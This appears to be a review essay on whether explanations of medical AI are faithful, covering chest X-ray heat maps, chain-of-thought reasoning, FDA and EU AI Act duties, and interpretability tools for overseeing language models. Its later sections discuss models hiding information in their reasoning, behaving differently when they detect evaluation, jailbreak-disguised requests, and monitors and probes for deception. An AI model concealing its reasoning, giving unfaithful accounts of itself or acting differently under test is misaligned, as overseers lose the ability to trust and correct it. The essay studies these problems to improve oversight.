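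Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether a finding was present on a chest film, then repeated the question with another patient's film for which the correct answer was the opposite. One medical model answered yes to every question. Three other language models changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had first got right. A conventional image classifier did only slightly better, at about 60%. Some of the unchanged answers may be ordinary mistakes about the second film. The study tested yes-or-no answers, not written reasons, but if a model would have given the same answer for a film with the opposite finding, a written description of a feature such as the pleural line can't explain that answer.

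In a blinded comparison by Sharma and colleagues, models' written reasoning about films was also less factually correct than radiologists' spoken reasoning, and less well tied to locations on the film. Inaccuracy is a separate fault from unfaithfulness, and a radiologist with the film at hand has a better chance of catching it.

### Whether physicians notice

There is little direct evidence on whether physicians can recognize unfaithful reasoning. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the five physicians rated replies to ordinary patients' questions. They flagged silent corrections, where a reply makes an error and then proceeds as if it hadn't, in at most 3.3% of ratings. These questions contained no planted suggestions, so the ratings don't show how the physicians would have done with them. The nearest evidence comes from *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues,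 2026), in which two physicians flagged almost none of the answers that left out the patient's diseases because of a hidden instruction.

There is little reason to expect physicians to notice when a hint planted in the prompt has influenced a model's answer, because the written reasoning contains so little evidence of it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning accepted its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis.

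Software may do somewhat better if it can read the trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave a second language model the clean question and either a trace or a response, and asked how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers, the second model detected 46% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers from its traces but only 9% from its responses. For the smaller model, it detected 18% from either. Adding a description of typical warning signs raised the best figure to 78%, but the researchers wrote the description after studying the same data, so it may work less well on new cases.

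### When the written steps have to matter

The best argument for trusting written reasoning is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without it. A model performs a limited amount of calculation for each word it writes. If a problem takes more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text must contain part of the calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

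Suppose a model calculates a dose of paracetamol syrup for a child who weighs 14.2 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 24 mg per milliliter. The model writes that the child needs 213 mg, then that this is 8.9 ml. A tester can change the 213 to 312 and let the model continue from there. If the model now writes 13 ml, it used the written figure. If it still writes 8.9 ml, it got the volume without needing that figure. Barez and colleagues describe models not using a figure they had written in geometry, giving the longest side of a triangle as 16 in one step and correctly using 13 in a later one.

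The argument holds only under certain conditions, the first being that the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. This depends on the model as well as the task, since a stronger model may not need to write out steps that a weaker one does. The medical exam questions that Xu, Gao and colleagues used mostly seem to fail this condition, because direct answers were about as accurate as those with written reasoning. Their results therefore don't rule out that written reasoning is more faithful on harder clinical problems.

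An overseer can rely on a model's written steps to reveal an influence only if the influence itself needs written steps, and many don't. A model can copy a suggested answer without any calculation, even when solving the question properly would take pages. It can also base a diagnosis on a chest drain visible in an X-ray without writing any steps. A model could therefore need written steps to work out a treatment plan and still take the diagnosis at the start of the plan from a shortcut it never mentions.

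Finally, the words have to mean what they appear to mean, and someone has to be able to read them. Young cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which models hid information in ordinary-looking reasoning. Levy and colleagues, whom *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites, suggest treating the text as stored intermediate results instead of as a message to a reader. Companies that sell the leading models generally withhold the full trace, so a hospital may receive only the response, which in these studies left out far more than the trace did.

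Deciding whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax probably fails the first two conditions. Image classifiers do this without writing anything, and a chest drain in the image can affect a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. A model that calculates a dose from several measurements is more likely to meet the conditions, provided the manufacturer has altered the intermediate figures and shown that the dose changes with them.

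## Which legal duties an explanation can help meet

A manufacturer that wanted to sell the pneumothorax classifier with its heat map in the US and the EU would have to back each claim in its compliance file with evidence. For most of the legal duties involved, the heat map is weak evidence or the wrong kind.

### The heat map in the compliance file

The heat map can't help meet the US exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, because software that analyzes images doesn't qualify. An explanation might matter for a companion product that reads the radiologist's report, recommends a follow-up and ranks the inputs that mattered most. To support the ranking, the manufacturer could alter the top-ranked input in a few hundred records and check that this changes the recommendation more often than altering a low-ranked input does. Clinicians would probably learn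 more from seeing the inputs, the guideline criteria those inputs met and any missing values than from the ranking.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that a hospital be able to interpret the output. Here the map can support a claim about location, such as "the score depended mainly on the highlighted region." The manufacturer could test this claim by filling in the region, as Jaheen did with breast lesions. Because the highlight may cover both the drain and the air, the manufacturer could then remove only the drain from the image.

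But a radiologist interpreting a flag mostly needs to know how likely it is to be right, which no heat map shows. According to the summary that the FDA (2026) published for CXRDetectAI, a triage tool for pneumothorax and pleural effusion, the tool had a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 96.8% for pneumothorax on 839 test films. About 90% of its pneumothorax flags were therefore correct, but 23% of the test films showed a pneumothorax. If only 2% of a hospital's films did, and the error rates stayed the same, the share of correct flags would be

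$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.974}{0.02 \times 0.974 + 0.98 \times 0.032} \approx 0.38$$

A calibrated probability, adjusted to the hospital's own patients, would give the radiologist this kind of information for each film.

For human oversight under Article 14, the manufacturer would have to show that radiologists reject wrong flags more often with the map than with the score alone, without also rejecting more correct ones. An ordinary reader study may contain too few errors to show this. At CXRDetectAI's error rates, 240 films, half with a pneumothorax, would include about three missed cases and four false alarms, so the manufacturer would need to add films that the classifier gets wrong. Earlier experiments give little reason to expect that the map would help. In the study of patients with respiratory failure, explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. A calibrated confidence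 level or a first reading without the software might help more.

The instructions for use must describe the system's explanatory capabilities where applicable, so a manufacturer that supplies a heat map would have to describe it. The description should name the method and include its deletion-test results. The classifier's limits matter more. CXRDetectAI's test included only 23 pneumothoraces smaller than 3 cm, of which the tool found 21. A hospital that wants to catch small pneumothoraces early should know that this detection rate comes from so few cases.

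The instructions should also report external validation, meaning tests at hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA's 2023 summary for qXR-PTX-PE, another triage tool, describes a good example. About 74% of the tool's training films came from India and 3.9% from the US. The manufacturer tested it on 613 US films from sites that had not contributed to training. The tool found 190 of 201 pneumothoraces and raised 15 false alarms on the other 412 films. This result is much better evidence than a heat map would be that the tool doesn't depend on one hospital's markers, although it wouldn't rule out dependence on chest drains, which hospitals everywhere use.

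A patient who asks for reasons will rarely need the map. Article 86 doesn't cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It could apply if the classifier counted as emergency triage, but the patient would then probably want to know why they had waited, which the hospital could answer from its records. If the hospital also claimed that the patient would have moved up the queue without some feature of the film, it would have to support that claim by rerunning the classifier on an altered film.

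Once the classifier is on sale, someone has to monitor whether its performance declines. Changes in its heat maps could be a misleading warning sign, since Lago and colleagues found that maps for synthetic mammograms changed noticeably with radiation dose and image rotation while the model's accuracy stayed stable. Comparing the classifier's flags with radiologists' final reports measures errors more directly. GE HealthCare's *Treat AI like a resident* cites interviews with 16 US and European radiologists, where this comparison was the most common form of monitoring, but staff mostly did it by hand and after the fact.

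### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Some researchers have tried to work out which explanation methods suit which legal duties. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs, including LIME and SHAP but not Grad-CAM. The scoring works as follows:

1. A legal expert on the team interpreted what each article requires of an explanation. The possible requirements include crediting only features that matter, omitting none that do, staying stable under small changes and being brief.
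2. Each requirement carries a weight of 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if preferable and 0.5 if partial.
3. The team gave every method a mark from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT-4o proposed the first marks, and the researchers then revised all of them in light of the literature.
4. They divided the marks by 5, took weighted averages for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and averaged whichever of these the article requires. They excluded methods of the wrong kind, such as one that explains single outputs when the article requires documentation of the whole model.

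These are the results for three methods under Article 86, with LIME's figures calculated from the published marks. Anchors looks for short if-then rules that nearly always lead to the same output.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity (brevity) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

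SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76.

Faithfulness counts for a lot in this scheme, but the researchers did not test it on any model. SHAP's perfect score comes from two marks of 5, for crediting only the features that matter and for omitting none. Those marks can't hold for every model and every version of SHAP, because one version can credit a lab value that the model doesn't use. If both marks fell to 3, SHAP's overall score would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would take first place. The researchers found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't affect the rankings, but they did not test changes to the marks.

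Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods. A manufacturer could reasonably use them to draw up a shortlist, but citing SHAP's 0.84 in its file would show only that it had chosen a well-regarded method.

### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions a user may draw from it. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22, so age lowers the predicted risk. This does not guarantee that patients of about the same age have similar values, or that the predicted risk would rise if the patient were older, though a doctor might assume either.

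To make the card, software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values against age. It then changes each patient's age, keeps everything else fixed and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction depends on age only if these lines are close together. In one case the SHAP values seemed to rise with age, but raising the patient's age lowered the prediction.

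Günther and colleagues also prove when this reading is approximately valid. Suppose the model has $d$ inputs and that, among similar patients, fixing any one input leaves an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in that input's SHAP value. Then a sum of separate curves, one for each input, approximates the model for those patients with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With 10 inputs the limit is $100\varepsilon$, so the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is very small.

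Unlike the scoring scheme, a card tests the manufacturer's own model. It checks a particular interpretation of the explanation by running the model on changed inputs, much like removing the drain from a film. The check covers only the patients in the sample, and Günther and colleagues developed the cards for tabular data, not images. They have not yet tested whether cards reduce misreadings.

A card for the pneumothorax heat map might state that the map highlighted the drain on 150 of 200 test films with drains, and that removing the drain from the image canceled the flag on 60 of the 200. It might also state that a highlight at the edge of the lung doesn't mean the software detected a pleural line. These numbers are invented, but a manufacturer could measure real ones.

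Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet Article 13, and that hospitals could draw on them when answering patients under Article 86. They note that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the patient the same right. Much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing, because a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. If those standards required only that an explanation be present, few providers would have reason to produce a card.

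Lago and colleagues propose a similar scorecard for medical images, which reports the results of their four checks, the method's audience, and its known failures. Completing it would therefore directly require evidence of faithfulness, though it is a research proposal, not FDA policy.

### The radiology framework

In the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026) write that explanations in medical imaging must be technically robust, adapted to the user and matched to the clinical task.

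Technical robustness comes first and includes faithfulness. The framework calls for sanity checks and for clarity about what a highlight means. A highlighted region may be *sufficient*, meaning the model would make the same prediction from it alone, or *necessary*, meaning the prediction would change without it. In the earlier model that flags a film with either a drain or a pleural line, the drain is sufficient, but it isn't necessary when the line is also visible. A caption stating which meaning applies would prevent some misreadings.

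The framework also draws on a comparison in which most saliency methods located pneumothoraces no better than a map that marked the same average position on every X-ray. In another experiment, a sham aneurysm detector found almost no aneurysms, yet radiologists did no worse with its saliency maps than with those of a high-performing model. Researchers who checked only whether the maps made radiologists perform worse could therefore have approved maps from a useless model.

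Matching the explanation to the task is sensible. A box can help a radiologist search a film, but it can't explain an estimate of bone age, which depends on the whole hand. Adapting explanations to users is riskier, because training software on clinicians' preferences, as the framework proposes, could reward plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. The framework does call for rechecking reliability as the explanations change. It lists what developers, vendors and hospitals should examine, but it doesn't give regulators a test with a pass mark.

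### What cleared products show

CXRDetectAI and qXR-PTX-PE flag a case without showing the radiologist a heat map or marking the original film, and neither manufacturer intends its tool to direct attention to any part of the image. For clearance, both manufacturers had to show an AUROC above 0.95. CXRDetectAI's manufacturer also had to show that the lower confidence bounds for the tool's sensitivity and specificity were above 80%.

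Adding a heat map would probably move the classifier into another regulatory category, medical image analyzers, which "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to parts of an image. The FDA (2025) cleared one such device, ChestView US, which draws boxes around suspected abnormalities on chest films, with solid lines for higher confidence and dotted lines for lower. It labels a pneumothorax "pleural space abnormality", which can also mean fluid.

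The manufacturer tested the software alone on 3,884 cases, where it reached an AUROC of 0.973 for pleural abnormalities. The manufacturer then had radiologists and emergency physicians read 240 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. With the software, AUROC for pleural abnormalities rose by 0.034 for radiologists and 0.127 for emergency physicians. The comparison was with no software, so it doesn't show how much the boxes helped beyond the predictions alone. The summary reports no test of whether the boxes reflect what drove the software's confidence.

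That omission makes sense for a box, which is meant to indicate that something in the patient is abnormal, because radiologists can check that against the film. But when a heat map is presented as showing why the software flagged the film, that is a claim about the model, which a reader study can't confirm.

### Does the law require too little?

One view is that it does. A manufacturer can supply a heat map, prove that its classifier is accurate and that readers do better with the software, and never show that the map reflects the model. Performance figures can also leave the reason for an error open. CXRDetectAI's percentages and group sizes imply the following counts for pneumothorax, where "medical device" means any hardware visible on the film, not only a drain:

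| Films | Pneumothoraces found | False alarms on films without one |
|---|---|---|
| With a medical device | 132 of 134 (98.5%) | 9 of 87 (10.3%) |
| Without a medical device | 53 of 56 (94.6%) | 12 of 562 (2.1%) |

False alarms were about five times as common when a device was visible. The manufacturer attributes this to devices that resemble disease. The tool might also have learned that drains tend to accompany a pneumothorax. Comparing false alarms caused by drains with those caused by similar-looking tubes could help tell these possibilities apart.

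The same table supports the other view, that regulators are right to ask for proof of performance. About 71% of the pneumothorax films showed a device, compared with 13% of the others, so a tool that relied on devices could have looked good overall. But CXRDetectAI found 53 of the 56 pneumothoraces on films without a device, which it is very unlikely to have done by relying on devices alone. Establishing this did not require a heat map. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, likewise conclude that explanations can support compliance with the AI Act but can't replace clinical validation. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises treating explanations as information for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

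The case for performance evidence is stronger when regulators are deciding whether to allow a product on the market, provided the tests include patients without the suspected shortcut. But that evidence doesn't support a manufacturer's claim that its heat map shows why the software flagged a film. US law may already cover such claims, since the FDA reminds companies in its clearance letters that device labeling must be truthful and not misleading. If a manufacturer makes this claim in its manual, the FDA could ask what happens to the flag when the highlighted feature is removed. A manufacturer without an answer could instead describe the highlight as a suspected location and test it against radiologists' outlines.

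## Overseeing more capable AI systems through explanations

Unlike a chest X-ray classifier, which does one narrow job and whose answers a radiologist can check, a general-purpose language model does many jobs, often with nobody checking. Some developers and researchers therefore want to oversee such models partly by explaining what happens inside them. In this explanation-based oversight, people use the explanations to decide whether to trust, deploy or stop an AI system. The medical evidence is relevant because the main tests for heat maps also work on explanations of language models.

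### Sensible features in untrained models

The closest parallel is the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used to check whether heat maps depend on what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's internal activity. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word, so the features could not correspond to anything in the text.

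They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder:

1. A second language model read passages that strongly activated the feature and wrote a description of it.
2. It then saw passages with certain words marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active.
3. AUROC measured how often it was right.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The trained and randomized versions differed more in the smallest models. A developer who reported a high average score for a large model could therefore have gotten nearly the same score from a randomized version that had learned nothing.

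An untrained network can produce sensible features because text already has structure. Suppose a word's input vector is $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where $z$ lists the few concepts present and $D$ gives each concept a direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

An autoencoder can still find the same few concepts, in new directions. The features are real, but they come from the text rather than the model, much as the outline of a bird comes from the photograph and not from the classifier.

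In the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the randomized models usually responded to only one or a few. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they argue that a high average score doesn't show it.

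In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and held part of the autoencoder at or near random values. One version had random feature directions, another had random rules for what activates each feature, and a third could adjust its directions only within a fixed angle of their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, these partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones.

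| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting named concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is less random than it sounds, because its features had plenty of room to learn. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, each could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good scores from this version are therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than good scores from the two fully frozen versions.

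In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. They found the common features and missed nearly all of the rare ones. This matters for oversight because a feature that is active only when a model is about to do something dangerous would probably be rare.

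### Controls for claims about a model's insides

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity predicted this better than chance.

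Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations. It doesn't solve the harder problem that even a random network preserves information about the words it receives, so beating chance is too low a bar. The same analysis has to find more in the trained model than in a randomized one. This needn't cost much. If a researcher analyzes $B$ randomized versions and $k$ of them score at least as high as the real model, the p-value is

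$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 versions and none scoring as high, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

More specific claims need more specific controls. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes two controls for claims that a particular direction in a model's activity carries information about which answer a cue pointed to. One shuffles the answer labels and refits the direction, which shows how large an effect the fitting procedure produces by itself. The other pushes the model's activity in a random direction that matches the activity's usual pattern, which shows whether any ordinary direction would have changed the output as much.

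Passing such controls still doesn't prove that an explanation is right. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers linked each autoencoder feature to the next word that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. They accepted the link if the word appeared more than four times as often as usual. This test rejected all 16 fake features. The researchers then subtracted 405 accepted features from the model, one at a time, and compared the damage to its predictions of the linked word $C$ with the damage to its other predictions:

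$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the increase in prediction error. The link counted as supported if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and predictions of the word itself got worse. This happened for 45% of the accepted features and 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels were informative, but more than half failed this direct test of what the feature does. Some may have failed because other parts of the model compensated when the feature was removed.

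### Autoencoders against a simpler detector

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether sparse autoencoders could do a practical task, detecting harmful requests, better than a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes little compute and is fitted directly to the model's activity. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals.

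Both kinds of detector were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 features fit them and handled similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe fitted to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity was also worse, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

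The team had expected readable features to generalize better because they would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team made autoencoder research a lower priority. The features did help the team debug its data by revealing irrelevant differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could expose such patterns about as well. They also tried adding autoencoders to a set of simpler detectors, but found no way to do so that consistently improved on the simpler detectors alone.

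A linear probe is hardly an explanation. It shows that a model's activity contains information about harmful intent, but not that the model uses the information. Gichoya and colleagues' results on race have the same limit. This limit doesn't matter for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but it matters a lot to a developer who claims that a model refused a request *because* it recognized the harm.

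### Tracing a diagnosis and a sum

The best positive evidence comes from experiments that change the model's internal steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they traced how the features influenced one another and the answer, grouped related features under labels, and drew a diagram. They chose the labels before seeing the results of the next step, in which they suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

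In the medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances. The diagram showed that the pregnancy and blood pressure features activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a competing diagnosis, were also active.

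When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the competing diagnosis. A ranking of the inputs would have shown that pregnancy and blood pressure mattered, but a reader could not have used it to predict this question.

In the earlier arithmetic case, the model misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. Tracing that addition revealed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in a scientific citation, where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected from the explanation of the arithmetic.

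These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what the model does. It doesn't explain the pattern of attention, which moves information between words. Some interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. In another medical example, the model suggested asking a man with shortness of breath and swollen ankles about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was weighing two heart conditions against each other. They warn that the work doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

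### Searching for a planted flaw

Another way to test explanations is to give a model a known fault and see whether investigators can find it, much as Adebayo and colleagues pasted hospital tags onto X-rays. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a bad objective, such as exploiting a loophole in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

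This exercise is better evidence for oversight than a feature with a convincing name, because someone would have known if the investigators were wrong. But it doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because a semantic search, which finds text by its meaning without examining the model's activity, also did well. Future exercises would be more informative if some teams received a model with no planted flaw, since an overseer needs to know how often a method raises false alarms, as heat maps did in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

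### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A radiologist can outline a lesion, and a biopsy or later scan can often settle whether the outline was right. There may be no such benchmark for a system that does something better than any of its overseers. Plausibility is then an even worse guide than it is in radiology, because an accurate account of an unfamiliar method might sound wrong, while a false account in textbook terms would sound fine. Overseers who can't judge whether a model's strategy is sensible could still test an explanation by using it to predict the model's behavior and checking the result.

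Grad-CAM is also a fixed formula that nobody normally rewards for pleasing radiologists, whereas a language model's account of itself is one of its outputs, which developers train to satisfy people. One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises this problem for experiments in which researchers uncover a model's hidden goals by asking it. Commercial developers put far more effort into making a model seem friendly than experimenters do, so the same questions might reveal less about a commercial model.

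Such training might leave the model's internal activity more informative than its words. But developers could make that evidence unreliable too, by training a model until a detector monitoring that activity stops raising alarms. Similarly, Akter and colleagues' training made heat maps look better without reliably making them more faithful.

Trial evidence, which medical regulators trust most, is also weaker for general-purpose models. A pneumothorax classifier scores a film the same way in a trial as in a clinic, but some language models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently as a result, which is a good reason to look inside them. Anthropic has studied this problem in its Claude Sonnet model, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, worked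 better there than more complex methods.

Access to the whole network is the biggest advantage over a heat map. Researchers can record every internal value, change any of them and rerun the model as often as they like. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this position as unusually favorable among the sciences. But an intervention can mislead if the model has several routes to the same answer. The earlier classifier needs either a drain or a pleural line, so a tester who removed only the drain might conclude that drains didn't matter. Removing the two separately and then together would reveal the rule. Large networks may have many more than two routes, and researchers don't know in advance which combinations to test.

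An outside regulator doesn't automatically get these advantages. If a developer publishes only a diagram of a model's internal steps, the regulator can do little more with it than a radiologist can with a heat map.

### How far to rely on interpretability

Amodei's April 2025 essay makes the most optimistic case. He argues that a model's behavior is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well, so overseers need something like an "MRI for AI". He would "bet strongly" on having such a tool within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. But he opposes requiring companies to run such scans yet, because nobody knows what a law should require. He recommends that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

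Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, accepts that a model's behavior can mislead but argues that evidence from its internals has equally deep problems. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and once held the view that the post criticizes. Showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism is much harder than finding signs of deception, since investigators may have missed the mechanism. Nanda therefore doubts that any current approach, internal or behavioral, can make superintelligent systems highly reliable, and suggests using interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. The main reservation is that large numbers of AI researchers might produce breakthroughs that nobody can foresee now.

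Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, are more pessimistic about reverse-engineering models, which they say has produced almost nothing useful in over a decade. They cite the saliency maps that barely changed when researchers randomized the model, and DeepMind's disappointing autoencoder results. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into a paragraph a person can understand. Any summary that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

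The compression argument is convincing against a complete explanation, but a regulator rarely needs one. A narrow question, such as whether a classifier's score depends on a chest drain, has a short answer however large the classifier is. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying models' insides, but they prefer to work from the top down, finding and adjusting patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. Those patterns need the same controls as autoencoder features, since a random network can also yield patterns that seem meaningful.

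By the end of 2025, Nanda had moved some way toward their view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the DeepMind team was disappointed with progress on ambitious reverse-engineering and had turned to specific safety problems with measurable results. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the chain of thought, and to develop complex ones only when those fail. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda had already described coming to favor probes because they work, even though they are boring.

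The three positions differ mostly on how reliable these tools can become, and none supports approving a model today based on its explanations. Amodei's target date is now close, and the 2026 tests described above don't suggest that the field will meet it. However, those tests used small open models, so they may be weak evidence about the tools that leading developers use internally.

### What a regulator should ask

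A regulator could still use an explanation to support a specific claim, such as "this model does not behave differently when it recognizes a test." Before relying on it, the regulator should check what the same method shows when the claim is false by construction. Randomizing the whole model is a sensible first control, but it is easy to pass. A better control for this claim would be a model that the developer has trained to behave differently in tests. If the method finds no difference in that model either, its result for the real model does not support the claim. The developer should report the results of every control it ran and how many features or directions it searched before finding the one it presents.

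The regulator should also ask the developer to make new predictions, written down before running the model, about what will happen if someone suppresses the relevant features or changes the prompt in a particular way. The regulator would choose some of the test cases. The swapped citation date and the change in a pneumothorax score after someone edits out the drain are good examples. Predictions that would come true under almost any explanation shouldn't count. "Suppressing these features will make the answers worse" is weak because disrupting a network in almost any way can do that, whereas "the model will ask about appetite" could easily have been wrong. The regulator also needs to see the cases where the method failed, because a method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts may still be useful to researchers but can't support a claim about how a model behaves in general.

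An explanation that passes both tests may still add nothing to evidence that is easier to obtain, as with Chapagai and colleagues' heat maps and DeepMind's autoencoders. The regulator should therefore ask how well the developer could have done with ordinary test results, direct questions to the model or a linear probe, and how much the explanation improves on them.

Combining methods helps more when they miss different cases. Suppose that reading a model's chain of thought misses 10% of dangerous actions and an internal monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, using both leaves only 2% undetected ($0.1 \times 0.2$). If the monitor misses every action that the first method misses, 10% still go undetected, and the monitor adds only expense and false alarms. Nanda's case for combining imperfect safeguards relies on interpretability missing different cases from other methods. A developer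 can measure whether it does by running all the methods on the same planted flaws.
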